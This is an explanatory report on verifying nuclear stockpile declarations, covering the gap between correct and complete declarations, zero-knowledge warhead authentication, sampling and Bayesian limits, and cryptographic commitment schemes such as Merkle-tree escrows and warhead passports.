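# Authenticating Nuclear Warheads and Verifying That a Stockpile Declaration Is Complete

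## What a stockpile declaration claims, and the two ways it can be false

A nuclear stockpile declaration is a government's statement of how many nuclear warheads it holds, or how much material it has that could be used to make them. Some governments publish such figures voluntarily. The United States announced in 2010 that it had 5,113 warheads, and France said in 2008 that it would keep no more than 300. A treaty can also require a declaration, which then becomes the baseline against which the parties measure later cuts. *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials*, a 2014 study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, describes the simplest baseline as three totals, one each for warheads, highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium.

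A verifier must establish whether the listed items are what their owner says they are, and whether the owner has left anything off. The second is much harder. The US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) concluded that existing procedures and technology could verify declared stocks at declared sites with high confidence, but that hidden weapons and material were the largest challenge. Any agreement under which states declare their AI chips and data centres would face the same difficulty.

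### What a warhead is made of

A warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes, not the missile or aircraft that carries it. Every warhead contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium (HEU) or both. These fissile materials can sustain a chain reaction fast enough to cause a nuclear explosion. Plutonium forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and a reprocessing plant then separates it from the spent fuel. Enrichment plants produce HEU by raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from the 0.7 per cent found in nature to 20 per cent or more. Today's weapons use uranium enriched above 90 per cent, though the Hiroshima bomb used uranium enriched to about 80 per cent.

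The physicist Fetter points out in *Stockpile declarations* (2003) that fissile material is the hardest and most expensive part of a weapon to produce, so a state's stock of it limits how many warheads the state can build. That is a good reason to declare material as well as warheads, because a warhead count alone doesn't show how many more the state could build.

Inspectors estimate how many weapons a quantity of material could make by using the "significant quantity" defined by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear material in states that have renounced nuclear weapons. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for HEU, including unavoidable losses in processing and manufacture. Fetter put the US military plutonium stock in 2000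 at 99.5 tonnes, or more than 12,000 significant quantities. Even an honest account of material leaves room for doubt, because a one per cent error in that total would equal about 120 significant quantities.

### Correct is not the same as complete

A declaration is correct if everything on it is as described. It is complete if the owner has left off nothing that belongs there.

Suppose a state declares ten warheads, gives a serial number for each and says that all ten are in one depot. Inspectors test ten containers there and find a genuine warhead in every one. The declaration is correct but incomplete, because the state has two more warheads in a warehouse in another province. The inspectors could not have discovered this at the depot, since they would have recorded the same ten passes if the warehouse had been empty.

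Better instruments would not have helped them, and neither would a zero-knowledge protocol, a test that convinces an inspector that an object is a warhead and reveals nothing else about it. Random sampling cannot find an undeclared warhead either, because inspectors draw the sample from the declaration. As Fetter explains, checking a small random sample of declared items can make inspectors confident that the whole declaration is accurate.

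Testing blocks one way of hiding a warhead. The owner could put a dummy in one of the ten containers and drive the real warhead to the warehouse. The declaration would be both incorrect and incomplete, and a good test at the depot would expose the dummy. NTI lists such fakes among the basic ways to withhold warheads. A more careful cheat would leave the warhead off the list, so inspectors would have nothing to test.

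Completeness also depends on what the parties have agreed to declare. If a treaty covers only warheads mounted on missiles, a state can keep others in a bunker and leave them out of its declaration without violating the treaty.

### What watching dismantlement leaves open

NTI reduced the problem to a short piece of bookkeeping. At any time after the declaration:

*total warheads = (declared at the start − dismantled since) + undeclared at the start + made secretly since*

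Inspectors who watch a state dismantle its declared warheads can work out how many declared warheads remain, but they learn nothing about warheads the state withheld from its declaration or secretly built afterward. If a state declares 1,000 warheads and dismantles 900 of them under inspection, it has 100 left if it was honest. If it withheld 200 at the start and secretly built 50 more during the dismantlement, it has 350.

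| Dismantled so far | Declared warheads left | Honest state's total | Cheating state's total | Hidden share of the cheating state's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 17% |
| 400 | 600 | 600 | 825 (25 made secretly) | 27% |
| 900 | 100 | 100 | 350 (50 made secretly) | 71% |

The inspectors would file identical reports on the two states. Both appear to have cut their arsenals by 90 per cent. In fact the cheating state has gone from 1,200 warheads to 350, a cut of about 71 per cent, and a treaty partner that honestly went down to 100 now faces an arsenal three and a half times its own. The hidden stock grew only from 200 to 250, but it went from a fifth of the declared stock to two and a half times its size. An undeclared stock that the parties could tolerate at today's numbers might therefore be intolerable after deep cuts.

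A state could divert warheads or components during dismantlement and move them to a hidden site, so inspectors have to track the components as well as count the warheads taken out of service. NTI still sees considerable value in monitoring the declared stock, because if the state ever reveals its hidden warheads, inspectors can add them to a number they already trust. This is reasonable, but it helps only after the hidden warheads have been revealed.

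### Where undeclared warheads could come from

The two unknowns in the equation have different origins, and a verifier would look for them in different places. The National Research Council listed the ways a state could come to have undeclared weapons and the source of material for each.

| Route | Source of the fissile material |
|---|---|
| Move existing warheads to a secret storage or deployment site | None needed |
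| Receive warheads from another state | None needed |
| Assemble new warheads at a secret site | Existing material that the state never declared |
| | New production at a secret plant |
| | Covert diversion from declared stocks or a declared plant |
| | Material from another state |

The most straightforward way to keep undeclared warheads is to hold back existing ones. The state moves some of them to a secret site and declares either that it never produced them or that it dismantled them long ago. It needs no new material or factory. Because the false claim is about the past, the evidence against it is largely in old records of assembly and dismantlement.

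A state needs plutonium or HEU to assemble new warheads. If it left some out of its original declaration, it can use that material without running a reactor or an enrichment plant. This makes an undeclared store of plutonium nearly as worrying to a verifier as an undeclared store of warheads, and it is why estimates of past production matter so much. A state without such a store has to build and operate a secret production plant, which gives other states more to detect.

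The National Research Council concentrated on retained warheads, undeclared material and secret production, and set aside other possibilities. It expected IAEA-style safeguards to detect any significant diversion from declared stocks. If a state openly seized its declared material, everyone would have warning. The Council argued that transfers from abroad only move the false declaration from one country to another, provided that all the states concerned accept equivalent monitoring.

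No such monitoring covers the warhead stocks of the nuclear-armed states today, so a verifier could not dismiss a transfer on those grounds. NTI's equation also has no separate term for warheads that arrive from abroad after the start, and anyone who uses it where a transfer is plausible should add one.

### Why earlier treaties counted missiles

No treaty between the United States and Russia has limited either side's total stock of warheads. Negotiators mostly limited the missiles, launchers and bombers that deliver them. According to Fetter, they did so because delivery vehicles are much easier to count than warheads, far harder to hide, and much more expensive to produce and maintain, and because a state's capacity to deliver warheads over long distances matters more strategically than the number it has in store. DeLand (2013), writing for Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory,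 notes in *Future Verification Challenges for Nuclear Arms Reductions* that the emphasis on delivery vehicles and deployed systems also made inspections less intrusive.

Inspectors got closer to the warheads over time. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and its inspectors monitored the destruction of missiles and the gates of missile factories. Under START I, signed in 1991, inspectors counted launchers. The parties then calculated warhead numbers by attribution, counting each type of missile or bomber as carrying an agreed number. START I defined a warhead as "a unit of account", and the US State Department explained that the term never described a physical object. Inspectors did not count the warheads actually deployed on missiles until New START, in force from 2011, and then only on randomly selected missiles. They used radiation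 detectors under both START treaties, but only to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

In April 2014 the United States reported 1,585 deployed strategic warheads under New START, and in the same month announced a total stockpile of 4,804. The treaty figure covered about a third of the total. The rest included reserve warheads in storage and tactical warheads for shorter-range use. Fetter described the worry that one side could quickly break out of a treaty by loading its reserve warheads onto missiles and bombers it already had.

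Washington and Moscow tried to go further. In September 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange detailed information on their total stocks of warheads and fissile material. The United States presented a draft agreement in June 1995, but Russia declined to discuss it. Verifying such totals would have taken inspectors well beyond missile bases. According to DeLand, a system covering stored warheads might have to include places such as storage depots, support facilities, bases for shorter-range weapons and Department of Energy sites.

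### Limits and inspections since New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). The cap of 800 included empty launchers, but no cap covered warheads in storage.

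The exchange of information under the treaty had broken down well before that. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending implementation, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The last totals the two countries exchanged date from September 2022 (Lewis 2026, *The 700 Club*).

Any remaining restraint between the United States and Russia is informal. In September 2025 President Putin proposed that both sides keep to New START's central limits for another year, but Washington never formally answered. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. Negotiators reportedly discussed a six-month understanding, which US officials did not confirm. The Trump administration wants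 a new treaty that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and deals with China's growing arsenal, but China said in February that it would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that the United States and Russia now have no legally binding limits, inspections or verification regime between them. The IAEA's inspections in states without nuclear weapons rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so New START's end did not affect them.

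On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Lewis proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to deploy no more than 700 missiles and bombers. All three are already under that limit, with 659 for the United States and 540 for Russia in 2022 and about 492 for China in 2025. They could verify the count by satellite, without admitting inspectors. The proposal is practical because it does not limit warheads, but Lewis acknowledges that it would not stop China from moving towards parity in warheads. He argues that an agreement to cut warheads would need inspections beyond any that China has accepted in any context.

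Published warhead totals vary in quality. The US total, 3,748 in September 2023, is the government's own count. The totals for Russia (about 4,600) and China (more than 600) are US estimates that the head of US Strategic Command gave to Congress in March 2026. No treaty has ever given foreign inspectors the right to check any of these totals.

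## Testing a presented warhead, and what a pass does not show

Inspectors cannot open a warhead because its design is secret and would help anyone trying to build one. Engineers have mostly tried to solve this with an information barrier, an electronic system that takes radiation readings from the object, keeps them hidden and shows only a green or red light. Both sides have to trust this system, but the host (the state that owns the warhead) worries that it will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. NTI reported in 2014 that no inspecting party had managed to authenticate such a system after the system had examined a classified item.

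*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a test that shows whether two objects are the same without measuring secret information or recording what either one looks like. The test adapts the zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographers invented in the 1980s.

### How the protocol works

The test works like an X-ray but uses fast neutrons. A beam passes through the object to a row or grid of detectors behind it, and fewer neutrons get through where the object is thick or dense. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny superheated droplets, which can turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. The detectors have no electronics to tamper with. The protocol depends on the bubbles staying in place, so that a second exposure adds to the count from the first.

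Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out the steps:

1. The two sides choose a reference item that the inspector accepts as a real warhead. The inspector might pick it from a deployed missile, where the host has good reason to keep real ones.
2. They agree on a number, N_max, which is the bubble count a detector would reach if nothing stood between it and the beam.
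3. The host, working alone, prepares a set of detectors for each item, including the reference. It exposes them in advance to the complement of the reference item's image, with many bubbles where the item blocks neutrons and few where it lets them through.
4. The inspector chooses the angle and the beam energy, and the host brings out the matching sets of preloaded detectors. The inspector then decides at random which set goes behind which item.
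5. They expose every item to the beam, and each side measures the beam with its own equipment.
6. They count the bubbles. If an item matches the reference, every detector shows about N_max and the final image is flat.

Suppose N_max is 1,000, and one detector sits behind a part of the genuine warhead that lets through enough neutrons to make 300 bubbles. An honest host preloads that detector with 700 bubbles. A dishonest host whose fake lets through enough neutrons for 400 might prepare a preload of 600 for the fake.

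| Item in the beam | Preload | Bubbles added by the beam | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Fake | 700 | 400 | 1,100 |
| Fake | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Genuine | 600 | 300 | 900 |

A fake passes if the host can pair it with a preload made to match, so the inspector assigns the detectors, and only after the host has prepared them.

### Why the inspector learns nothing about the design

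If the host is honest, every detector finishes at about 1,000 whatever is inside the warhead, and the inspector agreed to that number before the test.

The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so a count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32. If the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles every time, only the 300 from the item would vary, and an inspector who saw enough tests could work out the 300 from the amount of scatter. The host therefore lets the preload follow a Poisson distribution too. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, here with a mean and variance of 1,000, so the inspector could have produced the same figures with a random number generator, without testing the item.

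This guarantee protects only a host that follows the protocol. If a fake doesn't match the preload, the leftover image reveals something about the objects, which gives the host another reason not to cheat. But an honest host can also lose secrets through a mistake. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a Sandia panel review, that a slight misalignment between the item and the detectors would leave visible edges in the image. If the beam failed to come on, the detectors would show the whole preload, which would reveal the design. A host would probably want to check the result privately before the inspector sees it, which would require a commitment procedure to stop the host from altering a bad result.

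### Why repeated trials catch a cheat

In the simplest case, there is one reference item and one fake, and the host's best plan is to prepare one preload for each. The inspector pairs preloads with items at random, so the host has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in each round. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, give the chance of catching the host after *n* rounds as 1 − (1/2)^*n*, which is 75 per cent after two rounds and 97 per cent after five.

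Testing many items together takes fewer rounds. In an example from the same paper, the host presents 25 items alongside the reference and prepares 26 preloads. If one item is fake, the host escapes detection only if the inspector happens to put the one odd preload behind it. The chance of that is 1 in 26, so a single round catches the host 96 per cent of the time. With two fakes, the chance of escape drops to 1 in 325, because there are 325 ways to choose two items from 26. Presenting 25 fakes is no riskier than presenting one, because only the reference needs a different preload, and the chance that it gets the right one is again 1 in 26.

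Real measurements also make mistakes. Suppose the test fails to notice a mismatch with probability β. Philippe and colleagues calculate that a cheat's chance of surviving one round with *n* items is then at most

*1/n + β(1 − 1/n)*

With ten items and a β of 10 per cent, this comes to 19 per cent. A second independent round would reduce it to about 4 per cent. The inspector can run more rounds, but each measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, and Marleau and colleagues doubted that anyone could make many more than a few tens of measurements per object.

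The 2014 proposal relied on calculations. Two years later Philippe and colleagues tested the method on 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel hidden under a hood, using seven detectors with about 1,200 bubbles each. An arrangement identical to the reference gave a flat result, within the expected noise. Three of the four fakes they tried, made by reversing the pattern, adding a steel cube or removing one, produced differences that would arise by chance less than once in a trillion trials. The fourth, which swapped one steel cube for an aluminium one, was harder to detect, because a genuine item would give a result that uneven about 1.3 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that the method works, but that detecting small substitutions takes longer exposures or repeated tests. It used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

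Researchers have since worked mainly on the measurement. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), for example, comes from an MIT group that wanted a test to distinguish isotopes. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) mentions a recent protocol from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that uses deep learning. The 2026 paper still describes template verification as comparison with a "golden copy", an object that someone has already authenticated.

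### What a pass proves

A pass shows, to a stated level of confidence, that each item presented matches the reference. The reference must be trustworthy, because otherwise every item could match it and still be equivalent to an empty container, as Marleau and colleagues point out. A host might also build a fake designed to pass. Hecla and Danagoulian (2017) warn in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* that depleted uranium could pass for weapons plutonium in a fast-neutron measurement.

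*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* calls a protocol "complete" if it clears all real warheads and "sound" if it raises an alarm on all fakes. This use of "complete" can mislead, because it is unrelated to whether a stockpile declaration is complete.

A pass covers only the items presented. The claim that a state has no other warheads concerns every building, tunnel and vehicle in the country, so the host cannot prove it by presenting an object for measurement. *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024) proposes tracking warheads with cryptographic proofs about lists of them, but such proofs cover only the warheads listed. A pass also does not reveal the mass of material per warhead, which a verifier would need to convert an amount of missing plutonium into a number of weapons.

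Bayes' rule makes the point exact. It describes how far a piece of evidence should change someone's belief:

*odds after the test = odds before × (chance of a pass if the state hides 500 warheads ÷ chance of a pass if it hides none)*

Suppose the inspector starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that the state has kept 500 warheads off its list, which is odds of 1 to 4. Everything on the list is genuine either way, and the test clears a genuine item 99 per cent of the time. A pass therefore multiplies the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.99, or 1, so they are still 1 to 4, even after a thousand passes. A better test doesn't help, because it raises the chance of a pass equally whether or not the state is hiding warheads.

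*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, an earlier account of the idea by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, uses the same reasoning to explain that the warhead's design stays secret because the test does not change the inspector's beliefs about it. They intended that result, but the test also leaves the inspector's beliefs about hidden warheads unchanged, which was not a goal of the protocol.

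### What sampling adds, and where it stops

Inspectors wouldn't have to test every declared warhead. Suppose a state declares 1,000, of which 50 are fakes, and inspectors choose 60 at random. They miss all the fakes only if all 60 come from the 950 genuine items. The hypergeometric formula, which applies when nobody picks the same item twice, gives the chance of that. Here C(*a*, *b*) means the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*:

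*C(950, 60) ÷ C(1000, 60) = 950/1000 × 949/999 × … × 891/941 ≈ 0.042*

The sample therefore includes at least one fake about 96 per cent of the time. If the test detects every fake in the sample, this is also the chance of catching at least one. If the test missed one fake in ten, that chance would still be about 94 per cent.

A clean sample is evidence against fakes. If the inspector initially saw a 20 per cent chance that 50 of the 1,000 declared warheads were dummies, 60 passes would reduce it to about 1 per cent. Bayes' rule lowers the estimate because a state with 50 dummies on its list is much less likely to pass all 60 tests than an honest one.

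Smaller numbers of fakes are harder to find. With ten fakes among the 1,000, a sample of 60 would include one only 46 per cent of the time. NTI gives an approximate formula for the sample size inspectors need, assuming they reject the whole declaration if they find a single fake:

*sample = N × (1 − r^(1/D))*

*N* is the number of declared items, *D* is the number of fakes, and *r* is the risk of missing them all that inspectors are willing to accept. Setting *r* at 5 per cent gives these results:

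| What is wrong with a declaration of 1,000 items | Items to test for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| 50 are fakes | about 58 |
| 10 are fakes | 259 |
| 1 is a fake | 950 |
| All are genuine, but 500 other warheads are missing from the list | No number is enough |

The share of the list that inspectors must test depends on the number of fakes and hardly at all on the length of the list. To find ten fakes, they need to test about 26 per cent of the items, whether the list has 100 or 1,000. The parties therefore have to decide how few fakes would matter before they choose a sample size. Ten may be tolerable in a stockpile of 1,000 warheads but not in one of 100.

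Random sampling cannot select a warhead that isn't on the declared list, so NTI understates the limitation when it says that random sampling does "not fully address" concerns about clandestine items.

### How authentication helps with completeness

Authentication exposes dummies in a declaration and also stops a state from using them later, during dismantlement. Suppose a state honestly declares 1,000 warheads and then agrees to dismantle 900. If nobody tests what it hands over, it could include 200 dummies and hide the 200 real warheads they replaced. Inspectors would calculate that it had 100 warheads left when it had 300. The state would need no secret factory or new plutonium to do this. Hecla and Danagoulian therefore want inspectors to confirm that a warhead is genuine before its destruction counts towards a treaty obligation.

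The test prevents this only if inspectors also track the items. Otherwise the host could present the same real warhead twice, or swap it for a dummy on the way from the test to the dismantlement hall. NTI therefore lists two requirements besides authentication: a unique identifier for each item, and continuity of knowledge, meaning an unbroken record that nobody has moved or switched the item.

How much this should reassure an inspector depends on how they thought the state might cheat. Suppose they put the chance of hidden warheads at 20 per cent, split equally between the state placing 50 dummies on a list of 1,000 and leaving real warheads off it. After 60 clean tests, dummies are almost ruled out and the total suspicion falls to about 12 per cent. Nearly all of the remaining suspicion is that the state left warheads off the list, and the odds of that against an honest declaration are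 still 1 to 8.

An equal split of suspicion between dummies and omitted warheads is probably unrealistic. A careful cheat would avoid dummies, so the inspector should have mostly suspected omitted warheads from the start. Authentication is then useful mainly as a deterrent, because it forces a state that wants to keep extra warheads to hide them before it submits its declaration rather than divert them during dismantlement.

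## Drawing up a baseline declaration that cannot be changed later

How much inspectors can check depends on what the state has to declare. Fetter and *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2005 study, describe the same four levels of detail for warheads, from a single total to a list of every item. Both suggest adding historical data. With more detail, inspectors have more to compare with what they find, but a potential enemy also learns more.

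### From three totals to a full history

The simplest baseline consists of three totals, for warheads, HEU and plutonium. Inspectors could do very little with it because the totals don't identify a place to visit. Other governments could compare the totals with their own intelligence estimates, but those estimates can be inaccurate. The National Academies reported that the US estimate of Russia's stockpile might be off by as much as 5,000 warheads either way.

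The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a warhead. Fetter suggests that a disassembled warhead might still count until the state has destroyed a vital part, such as the high explosive, or stored the fissile parts separately.

The National Academies found no persuasive security reason for the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) to keep their warhead totals secret. Fetter gave a reason for states with small arsenals to do so. An enemy that has located 60 warheads and then learns that the total is 60 may think it can destroy them all in one attack. He also worried that public totals could set off an arms race between India and Pakistan.

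A more detailed declaration would divide the warheads by type and status, such as deployed, reserve or retired. Other governments could then check whether the numbers fit the missiles and bombers they can already count. For fissile material, NTI sets out seven options of increasing detail and considers a bare total too broad to verify. Inspectors get something to measure once the state separates out the material it no longer needs for weapons.

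A separate figure for the material inside warheads is more sensitive, because anyone could divide it by the number of warheads to get the average amount in each. Fetter considers such amounts design information that nuclear-armed states might share only with each other.

For on-site inspections, the declaration must state how many warheads are at each site, so that inspectors can count the warheads at a depot and compare the result. The main objection is that an enemy could use the list of sites to plan an attack. This matters less to the United States, Russia, France and Britain, which keep missile submarines at sea where an enemy cannot reliably find them. Fetter wrote in 2003 that China's forces could not survive a first strike by an enemy that knew where its warheads were. He also expected the United States to be reluctant to name its storage sites in Europe, where disclosure could provoke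 protests.

The most detailed declaration of current stocks lists every warhead by serial number, type, status and location. Inspectors can draw a random sample from it and look up any warhead they come across. But it would show where the whole arsenal was on a given day, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to reveal that openly at present.

A full history adds the number of warheads the state assembled and dismantled each year, and the material it produced, used and lost. NTI's draft form for HEU has lines for enrichment, recovery from spent fuel, transfers, nuclear tests, waste, naval fuel and the inventory difference, which is the gap between the stock the records imply and the stock the state measures. A verifier could check whether the history is consistent with the current stockpile, and whether both fit the intelligence other governments collected at the time. A history helps test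 completeness more directly than a longer list of current warheads would, because a state that hides a warhead also has to explain what happened to it.

A state might refuse because its old records are incomplete, or because honest gaps in them could look like hidden material. The draft agreement the United States gave Russia in 1995 asked for only a partial history: warheads dismantled each year since 1980 and material produced each year since 1970. The American who chaired the joint working group said some of its Russian members gave the impression that this went well beyond what they would consider.

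### What governments have published

NTI collected the declarations that governments had made up to April 2014.

| State | Warheads | Fissile material |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Exact totals, including 5,113 for 2009 and 4,804 announced in 2014 | Past production and current holdings of plutonium and HEU |
| Britain | Ceilings: 225 (set in 2010), then 180 by the mid-2020s (set in 2011) | Past production and current holdings of plutonium and HEU |
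| France | Ceiling of 300 (set in 2008) | Civil plutonium |
| Russia | Only the deployed warheads counted under New START (1,512 in April 2014) | Civil plutonium, and some military material declared surplus |
| China | None | Civil plutonium |

The civil plutonium figures come from a 1997 arrangement in which nine states, including all five in the table, agreed to make annual declarations. NTI listed no warhead declarations by India, Israel, Pakistan or North Korea.

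Only the United States had published an exact count of its whole stockpile. The British and French ceilings were promises not to exceed a number, and a government can later change such a promise without having made a false declaration. None of the five had published a breakdown of its whole arsenal by site, which is the minimum inspectors would need.

### Committing to a declaration without revealing it

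A state can fix the contents of a detailed list today without revealing them. Fetter suggested in 2003 that Russia and the United States exchange complete declarations in encrypted form and hand over the keys in stages. The National Academies also proposed using cryptography so that each state could control access to the information in its declaration. Later designs use cryptographic commitments, short codes that each fix a hidden text so that its owner can reveal the text later but cannot change it.

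The usual way to make a declaration that cannot be changed later is with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the text or find two texts with the same hash.

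The state adds a long random number to the text before hashing it. Without this, another government could hash "Site 4: 1 warhead", "Site 4: 2 warheads" and so on until it found a match.

A single hash of the whole declaration would force the state to reveal everything or nothing. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, lets it reveal one entry at a time. Here is a tree for a declaration with four entries:

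| Hash | What the state hashes to get it |
|---|---|
| A | "Site 1: 40 warheads" and a random number |
| B | "Site 2: 25 warheads" and a random number |
| C | "Site 3: 600 kg of plutonium" and a random number |
| D | "Site 4: 12 warheads" and a random number |
| E | A and B |
| F | C and D |
| Top hash | E and F |

The state hands over only the top hash. A year later it agrees to an inspection of Site 4, so it reveals the site's entry, the entry's random number, and hashes C and E. The inspectors hash the entry with its random number to get D, combine C and D to get F, and combine E and F to get the top hash. If the result matches the one they received a year earlier, the entry was in the original declaration.

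If the state now claimed to have only ten warheads at Site 4, D, F and the top hash would all change. The inspectors learn nothing about the contents of the other three entries, because C and E are only hashes. The method also works for long lists, since proving that one entry belongs to a list of 1,024 takes ten extra hashes.

*Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) proposes that states use cryptographic commitments to record the numbers, types and locations of their warheads well before they are ready to publish this information. The escrow is a sealed declaration that the state can open later, piece by piece.

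Philippe worked out an inspection procedure in an appendix to Göttsche and Glaser's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*. Each side would hand over a new list regularly, perhaps every 48 hours, with one hashed row per warhead. When inspectors named a site, the state would halt movements there and open every row for that site. If it opened 40 rows and the inspectors then counted 41 warheads, they would have found an undeclared one.

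The procedure does not need physical tags on the warheads. It also does not reveal the exact size of the arsenal, because the state can pad the list with dummy rows, so the number of rows is only an upper limit on the number of declared warheads. But inspectors can detect an undeclared warhead only at a site they visit.

### A sealed declaration for North Korea

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applies the idea to North Korea. Earlier US plans had asked the country to declare the location, type and status of all its nuclear weapons and to describe the facilities that made and stored them. If the talks then collapsed, the United States would still have had a map of targets. Under the proposed scheme, North Korean diplomats could instead bring a 256-bit code on a piece of paper. The code would commit North Korea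 to a complete declaration without revealing any of it.

The scheme uses a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, covering the map of the country. Each point has its own entry in a Merkle tree, and the entry commits the state either to a description of the site there or to the statement that there is none. Only 100 to 200 real sites were expected, but outsiders could not tell which entries were empty or how many sites the state had declared. When someone asks about a place, the state can answer only by opening that place's entry.

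Each site entry has two layers. The outer layer gives the facility's type, coordinates and status, and a hash of the inner layer, which lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium at the site. North Korea could therefore confirm that a site was declared and reveal its contents much later. The entry also contains a random number from the inspectors, which proves that the state made the commitment after receiving the number.

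In Philippe and colleagues' example, North Korea agrees to stop making weapons material and components and to leave its weapons where they are, while satellites monitor for movements between sites. It then reveals one site at a time as the talks progress, and inspectors check each site's contents against its sealed entry. Inspectors would learn more about the rest of the declaration if the sites were chosen at random, but North Korea might insist on beginning with sites that the United States already knew about.

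The scheme tests completeness through challenge inspections, which inspectors can demand at short notice when they suspect a site. If the United States thinks it has detected forbidden activity, it gives North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea opens the entry for that point. If the entry describes a site, the two sides plan an inspection for later. If it is empty, North Korea has to admit inspectors to show that nothing forbidden is going on there. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure would give North Korea a reason to declare everything at the start.

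The threat works because North Korea has to commit before it learns what the United States knows. If it could declare its sites one by one without a commitment, it could wait for the United States to name a hidden site and then add that site to the list.

How well this deters cheating depends on which sites the state leaves out. Suppose the United States knows about 60 per cent of the sites, and North Korea omits five without any idea which ones are known. The chance that all five are unknown is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. A careful cheat would instead omit its best-hidden sites. If the United States had only a 10 per cent chance of knowing about each of them, the chance that all five are unknown would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

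The scheme has other weaknesses. North Korea learns something about what US intelligence has found from every question about a location. The grid is coarse enough for a declared base and an undeclared bunker to share an entry, so the location alone would not expose the bunker. And an empty entry leads to an inspection only if North Korea honours its promise to allow one.

### The Warhead Passport

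The North Korean scheme fixes a declaration at one moment, but warheads are moved, repaired and eventually retired. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, describe a system that keeps a declaration up to date without revealing it. They designed it for the United States and Russia, with help from retired US officials who had worked with the warhead databases of both countries.

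Each warhead has a "passport", a sequence of entries that begins with a commitment to the warhead's initial record. Whenever something happens to the warhead, its owner adds an entry with the time, location, status, operation, people responsible and the identifiers of certain parts. The owner sends the other country a commitment to the entry. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so if the owner rewrites an old entry, its hash will no longer match the one recorded in the next entry.

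With each commitment, the owner sends a zkSNARK, a very short zero-knowledge proof that the new entry follows from the previous one under the treaty's rules. A computer can check the proof quickly without seeing the data. The rules require, for example, that time moves forward, that every location is on an agreed list and that a journey takes a plausible number of hours.

In one example, Russia sends a warhead by rail on a journey that should take 72 to 80 hours, and a blizzard delays the train by a day. Russia cannot produce the normal proof, so it flags an exception and explains the delay. The United States can accept the explanation or refer it to a joint commission.

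The proofs show only that the hidden entries obey the rules. To check whether the entries are true, each country can challenge the other at agreed intervals by choosing past commitments and asking it to open particular fields. Russia might ask for the location and operation in one US entry and learn that it records maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas. If the United States also opens the link to the previous entry, Russia learns that both entries concern the same warhead. Russia can then compare the answers with satellite images or inspection reports.

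Perry and Zhukov built a working prototype and measured its costs on rented cloud computers.

| Task | Average cost per update |
|---|---|
| Preparing the data for a proof | About 4 minutes 25 seconds |
| Making the proof | About 33 minutes |
| Checking the proof | Under 25 milliseconds |
| Size of the proof | 384 bytes |

The storage and computing requirements are manageable. Perry and Zhukov estimate that a treaty with 10,000 updates a day would require the parties to store about 22 gigabytes over 30 years, plus a small overhead. At the measured speed, preparing and making that many proofs would keep about 260 such computers running continuously. Much of the computing time comes from using an American and a Russian hash function together, because neither country would trust one chosen by the other. Neither function is efficient in this kind of proof.

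### A warhead that was never entered

Commitments help considerably once someone finds an undeclared warhead. With an ordinary declaration, the state could call the omission a clerical error or produce a backdated record. A passport system would require the state to open an earlier commitment that described that warhead at that place. If it could not, the other side would have clear evidence of a violation.

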